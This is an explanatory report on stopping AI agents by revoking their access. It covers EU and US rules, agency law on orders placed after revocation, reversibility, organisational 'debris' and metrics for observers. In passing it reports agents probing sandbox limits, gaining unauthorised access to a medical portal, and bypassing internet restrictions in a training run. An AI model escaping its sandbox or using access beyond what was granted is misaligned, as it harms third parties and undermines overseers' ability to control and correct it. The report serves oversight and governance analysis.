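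Making a stop control harder to use is a risky way to prevent abuse. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A firm could instead let everyone who works with an agent suspend it for an hour, and reserve full revocation for the agent's owner. Revoking every agent of a type could require two senior people, though either could act alone in an emergency and explain afterwards. Logging who stopped which agents, and why, would discourage misuse at every level.

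### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on stopping, but they mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. An agent that buys office equipment would probably not count as one. For a high-risk system, the Act sets these duties:

- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.
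- Under Article 26, the deployer must assign people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Under Articles 12, 19 and 26, the system must be able to record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

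The Act sets no maximum time for stopping a system. Its closest equivalent is the rule that a national authority must require the operator of a system that breaks the rules to fix, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority chooses, up to 15 working days. In those three weeks, an agent making 20 calls a minute around the clock could make about 600,000 calls. Perez points out that the Act gives no public authority the power to press the stop button itself.

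Of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez compared, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system in operation, while the others cover a service or its use. The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, but individual orders can still set a deadline. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take down one of its models in June.

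Official guidance in the United States is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have a way to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. It sets no time limit for deactivation. NIST's newer guidelines include a one-hour limit, but it applies to how long tokens remain valid, not to how quickly an agent must be cut off.

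The joint guidance on AI agents from Australia and its partners, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to give them no broad or unrestricted access. Under the guidance, staff should be able to interrupt a running task and return the system to an earlier, reliable version. Organisations should also test their plans for containing a compromised agent, and prevent agents from changing their own privileges or altering logs.

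The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise revoking elevated rights "immediately when finished" with a subtask, and South asks for "prompt" revocation of agents' credentials. Neither gives a time limit in seconds or minutes, so a firm that wants one must choose it and write it into its contracts.

### Orders placed before a supplier hears of the revocation

In the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, actual authority is the permission the principal has given the agent. Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, is what an outsider may reasonably believe the agent has, based on the principal's behavior. Revocation ends the actual authority but not necessarily the apparent authority. Blycha and colleagues explain that the principal remains bound to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and have not heard of the revocation.

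In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, a man had let a trader believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept ordering from the trader, who did not know about his insanity. The court held the husband liable for the goods.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts can apply these rules only by analogy. But a firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

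Suppose the purchasing manager revokes the agent's authority at 10:00. At 10:20 its sub-agent, which still has a working token, orders $3,000 worth of filters from a supplier that has taken the agent's orders for months. If nobody has told the supplier about the revocation, the firm may well have to pay. If the manager told the supplier at 10:05, the supplier would struggle to claim that it relied on the agent's authority, even though the token still worked. In either case, the firm is bound by orders the agent placed within its authority before 10:00.

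Agency law therefore sets no maximum time either. The exposure lasts until the outsider learns of the revocation or can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority. The manager can shorten it by writing to every regular supplier on the inventory's contact list as soon as she orders the revocation.

Letters may be too slow a way to announce a revocation when an agent deals with thousands of companies. Blycha and colleagues propose sending each revocation automatically to the other companies' systems and agreeing by contract that it counts as notice once it is recorded in a proposed register. The contract would also settle who bears losses in the interval. They acknowledge that without new legislation, an entry in the register might not count as notice to companies that never signed such a contract.

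## Whether revocable access makes AI deployments reversible

One reason for deploying an agent that may still have undiscovered faults is that the firm can take its access away again. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some faults appear only after deployment.
2. Correcting them requires stopping the agent from acting further.
3. Revoking the agent's access stops it.
4. The power to revoke will remain usable as the firm comes to rely on agents more.

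If all four premises are true, the deployment is reversible in the sense that the firm can stop the agent from having further effects and go back to working without it, at a loss the firm is able and willing to bear. The premises don't support the stronger claim that the firm can restore everything to how it was.

### How well the premises hold

Some faults almost certainly appear late. OpenAI reports that when its earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox (a closed environment for running agents), they stopped and returned to the user, but a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. So a firm that has used an agent safely for a year can't assume that the agent will behave as well after its provider changes the model. To address this, OpenAI uses what it learns from deployment to strengthen its evaluations before it expands access.

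Somebody also has to notice the fault before revocation can help. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal, and OpenAI did not notice for almost eight weeks, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

Withdrawing a single permission is sometimes enough to correct an agent, so the claim that correction requires stopping it is slightly too strong. In other cases, the fault is that the agent does too little. If it fails to reorder filters, for example, revoking its access makes the shortage worse unless a person takes over the ordering.

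The third premise holds for most of a careful firm's own systems, as long as the firm has listed the path and the system has not already accepted the action. It usually fails for a supplier's web shop.

The weakest premise is that the power to revoke will remain usable, because it is a prediction about how organisations will behave. As a firm relies more on an agent, it loses more by revoking the agent's token, even though the token is no harder to revoke. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests testing this premise by asking whether staff could do the task competently today without the system. The answer can change from yes to no while the firm's revocation tools stay the same, for example when the last buyer who knew the suppliers retires.

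Firms can guard against this by having a person do the buying one day a month, keeping a second agent from another provider, or giving agents only work that can wait. But these precautions cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a firm that needs to save will be tempted to drop them.

### What remains after the agent has stopped

Even a perfect revocation leaves past effects in place, which limits the argument that revocable access makes deployments reversible. The best reply is to deal with such effects before the agent acts. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend stating for each kind of action whether its effects can be reversed, compensated for, paused or none of these. Actions whose effects are harder to repair should require stronger checks beforehand. A purchasing agent might fill a cart freely but need a person's approval to buy a non-refundable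 ticket. Revocation would then mainly need to limit damage that the firm could repair.

Public documents about AI agents rarely give enough information to judge whether an agent's effects can be reversed. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 of them: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for descriptions of recovery, meaning a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an outside effect. Retrying a failed task did not count. Only two documents, both research papers, described recovery clearly. Another 38 described it partially, 20 were unclear, two lacked it, and it did not apply to one. By contrast, 40 documents clearly described the tools through which the agent acted.

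Many of the partial descriptions covered only local effects. A saved copy of a code repository can restore the files an agent changed, but it can't take back a notification that the change sent to customers.

The review measures what a reader can find out, which may be much less than what exists. For example, a vendor may have a good recovery procedure that it doesn't publish. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of a representative sample, one person did the main coding, and many of the papers were about other topics. Still, none of the 17 non-research sources, which customers are most likely to read, described recovery clearly.

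Some effects are changes in the organisation itself. Frimpong uses the term "debris" for what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, and distinguishes six kinds, each with a question for an auditor. The last column applies them to the purchasing firm.

| Kind | Question | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the organisation, even if it never harmed them? | Suppliers ignore genuine emails from the firm |
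| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for repairs today? | Nobody has the job of correcting wrong orders |
| Capability | Could staff do the task without the system? | The experienced buyers have left |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | The agent's supplier ratings are still in the accounts |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's output? | The workshop waits for a stock summary that no longer comes |
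| Equity | Do particular people still bear unresolved harm? | A supplier that the agent wrongly rated as unreliable gets no orders |

Frimpong's two main cases provide very different amounts of evidence. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. As of 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

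Amazon, by contrast, dropped an experimental hiring tool that had marked down women's applications, but, as Frimpong acknowledges, no public evidence shows whether the tool kept influencing recruiters afterward. Neither system was an agent that held credentials, so the cases are a poor guide to how often agents still have influence after they are withdrawn.

### Copies that other organisations run

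If the purchasing firm revokes its agent's access, a copy with the same model and instructions can keep working at another firm under that firm's credentials. If the copies share a fault, each operator has to revoke its own copy's access. A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it from every customer at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights people have downloaded. One firm's deployment can therefore be reversible even when the model's spread through the economy is not.

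A capable agent might also obtain access that nobody granted it, which an inventory of granted access would miss.

### Whether organisations will accept the loss

An organisation that can revoke an agent's access may still choose not to because it would lose too much by stopping the agent. Some of the best recent evidence on whether organisations are willing to revoke access comes from OpenAI.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on internet access and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. Before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that the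 gap was closed and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It decided never to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in that headline are counted from the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to about 25 September, so the wider pause probably lasted about six days.

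The pause seems not to have affected customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal use by employees and release to customers, and everything OpenAI says it resumed was for research or internal use. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products had also continued during a pause that summer.

OpenAI restored access only in part. It now trains these models without live internet access and will keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It has not said what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

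Outsiders could check little of this at the time. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

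OpenAI did accept real losses. In August, it said that meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company also chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Condon writes that it expects to pause again. But customers were not yet relying on the unreleased model or on the training runs. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms already use would cause far larger losses, so the September pause is only weak evidence that a company would do that voluntarily.

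Competition and demand both make stopping harder. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rival companies, though they might struggle to agree. Demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that OpenAI had temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers.

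A firm is more likely to revoke access if it decides beforehand which faults will trigger a revocation and how large a loss it will accept. It can estimate that loss in drills.

### What an observer could collect

An insurer, auditor or regulator could track whether agents are becoming harder to withdraw by collecting six figures from many organisations each year.

| Figure | What to collect | Sign of falling reversibility | How it can mislead |
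|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off times | The median and the slowest tenth, grouped by what the agents can do | The slowest tenth gets slower | Fast results for harmless agents can hide slow ones for agents that make payments |
| Slowest path | The time until each agent's last path closes | It gets longer, or more firms don't know it | It can rise because a firm has found a path it used to miss |
| Share of paths tested | Tested paths divided by known paths | It falls | A firm can raise it by leaving difficult paths off the list |
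| Oldest live credential | The time since a person last approved the access | It rises | A new token under an old grant looks recent |
| Agents with their own identity | Their share of all agents | It falls | Agents with separate identities may still share a key |
| Losses during drills | Money lost and work delayed until people take over | They rise faster than the harm that revocation would prevent | A firm can hold its drills on quiet days |

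The losses matter most for predicting whether revocation will remain usable, because the other five figures measure only the ability to revoke. A firm with excellent results on those five may still find that a day without its agents would cause losses it can't accept.

If firms have to publish a target, such as five minutes, they can meet it by testing only the easy paths. The observer can make this harder by choosing some paths at random and counting every untested path as unknown.

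Drills may also make a firm look better prepared than it is. Staff often know about the drill in advance, and it often involves only one agent and a working login system. In an emergency, several agents may go wrong at once while the only administrator who knows the database is on holiday. In OpenAI's September incident, an automatic stop failed, and staff took more than two hours to stop the run by hand amid confusion over whether they should. An unannounced drill at night, with one key employee unavailable, would be more realistic. Easier drills still help a firm estimate its minimum response time, because a firm that needs two hours in a drill will probably need at least that long in an emergency.

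The observer should also record what each figure is based on. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between a control that a firm has documented, one that researchers have seen in operation, and one that has changed an outcome. A written procedure for revoking a token is much weaker evidence than a log of the server refusing the token.

Firms have good reason to keep such figures private. Frimpong points out that an organisation that documents its failures candidly creates evidence that others can use against it, while competitors that stay silent avoid this risk. He therefore expects candid reporting mainly where regulators or large customers demand it, and recommends some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation. If reporting were voluntary, the firms with the least to hide would be the most likely to take part, so the combined figures would look too good.

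### Faster revocation with less reversibility

Suppose that every year a firm publishes the median time it takes to cut off an agent's access. Over two years, it buys better revocation software, connects its agents to many more systems and lays off its human purchasing staff.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Median cut-off time of tested paths | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Known access paths | 10 | 40 |
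| Paths tested | 10 | 12 |
| People who can do the buying by hand | 4 | 0 |
| Loss for each day without the agents | 800 dollars | 25,000 dollars |

The firm can truthfully announce that it now revokes access ten times faster. But it tests only 30% of the paths, down from 100%, and doesn't know how long the other 28 would stay open.

The larger change is that stopping the agents can become more expensive than leaving a fault in place. Suppose a fault wastes 5,000 dollars a day and takes a week to correct. Stopping the agents for that week saves 35,000 dollars. In the first year it costs 5,600 dollars, so the firm stops them. In the third year it costs 175,000 dollars, and the firm would probably leave the faulty agents running.

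Testing the remaining paths would not change that decision, because the firm would lose the same amount even if all 40 closed within two minutes. Training two employees to do the urgent buying might change it. If that cut the loss to 3,000 dollars a day, a week's stoppage would cost 21,000 dollars plus their wages, and the firm could afford to stop the agents again, even though cutting off their access would take just as long.
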